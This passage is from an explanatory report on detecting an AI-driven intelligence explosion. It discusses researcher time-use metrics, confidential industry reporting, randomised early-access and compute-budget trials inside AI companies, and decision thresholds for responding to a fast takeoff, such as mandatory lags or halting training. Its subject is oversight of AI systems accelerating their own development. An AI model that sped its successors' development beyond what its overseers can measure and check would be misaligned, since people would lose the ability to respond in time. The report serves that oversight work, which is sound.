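How researchers spend their time may be more revealing. If people stopped writing code and spent their days choosing between experiments that AI had designed, the change would show up in their time records before it affected a benchmark. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as somewhat harder to collect.

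They also suggest that companies report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. That could make more data available than METR could publish, and reduce the public's reliance on AI companies for details about the technology and its risks, which Chan and Huamani (2026) describe in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But industry totals, like the revenue data, can accelerate because the fastest-growing company has become a larger part of the total. Publishing the median company's growth rate as well would help to avoid this problem.

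A test that is met only when AI does all the research could detect acceleration too late. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

### Randomised trials inside companies

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve it. Companies could run some of these experiments cheaply. For example, when a new internal model is ready, a company could give it to a random half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest. Any difference between the two groups over those weeks would be due to the model or to chance, since hiring, funding and other new methods would affect both groups equally.

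A trial like this would measure how much each ECI point adds to research effort, which is the least certain link in the research loop. The loop would sustain itself if each point added at least 15%. At that threshold, teams with early access to a model 5 points better than the previous one would do about twice as much effective research as the others.

Large speed-ups wouldn't take long to detect. Suppose completion times for similar tasks vary by a typical factor of 2.7 (a standard deviation of 1 in natural-log units). An 80% chance of detecting a twofold speed-up would then require about 33 tasks in each group, which a large company could complete in weeks. A 1.2× speed-up would require about 470 in each group.

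Trials could also test whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomising compute budgets, isolating the role of data, and studying how results change with scale. Suppose AI has given every team ten times as much thinking, and a company halves the computing power of some teams at random. In the earlier model, where thinking and computing power matter equally at first, those teams' research output would fall by 14% if the elasticity of substitution were 2, and by 48% if it were 0.5. Even a rough experiment could tell these two cases apart, which 27 yearly observations of company spending could not.

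Trials also have drawbacks. Teams share code and ideas, so a team without the new model may still benefit from another team's use of it, making the effect look smaller. Researchers may postpone suitable tasks until they get access, making the effect look larger. A few weeks is also too short to show whether the extra experiments led to better models. Chan and colleagues say that trials comparing people with AI take significantly more effort than evaluations or surveys, and companies in a race may not want to withhold their best model from half their staff, even for two weeks.

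### Waiting for certainty

A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but takes longer. In the earlier example, where the pace starts at 2× and doubles after every two old-pace years of progress, it reaches 4× after 12 months and 8× after 18 months. A seven-month test would leave five months to respond before the pace reached 4×, while a 17-month test would finish only one month before it reached 8×.

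A false alarm has costs too. A company that halts training because of a few lucky benchmark scores delays useful products and may lose ground to less careful competitors. People would also be less likely to believe the next warning. If *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* is the cost of failing to act before a real takeoff, it is worth acting when the probability of a fast takeoff is above

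*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm would be as bad as missing a takeoff, the probability of a takeoff has to be above 50% to justify raising the alarm. If missing a takeoff would be nine times as bad, 10% is enough.

The more burdensome a response is, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Publishing measurements more often or giving outside evaluators more access would impose little burden, and would be justified even at a low probability of acceleration. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also mentions a mandatory lag before a company may use a new model for AI research. This would be more burdensome, but it would slow each cycle of models helping to develop their successors and give evaluators more time to take measurements. Halting training would need stronger evidence.

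In the example at the start of this section, a positive result from the test with frequent false alarms raises the probability from 20% to 35%. That would justify a response when missing a takeoff would be at least twice as bad as a false alarm, but not when the two would be equally bad. A positive result from the test with few false alarms raises the probability to 55%, which is just enough to justify a response in both cases.

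Crossing an early warning threshold does not necessarily mean immediate danger. In its review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold.
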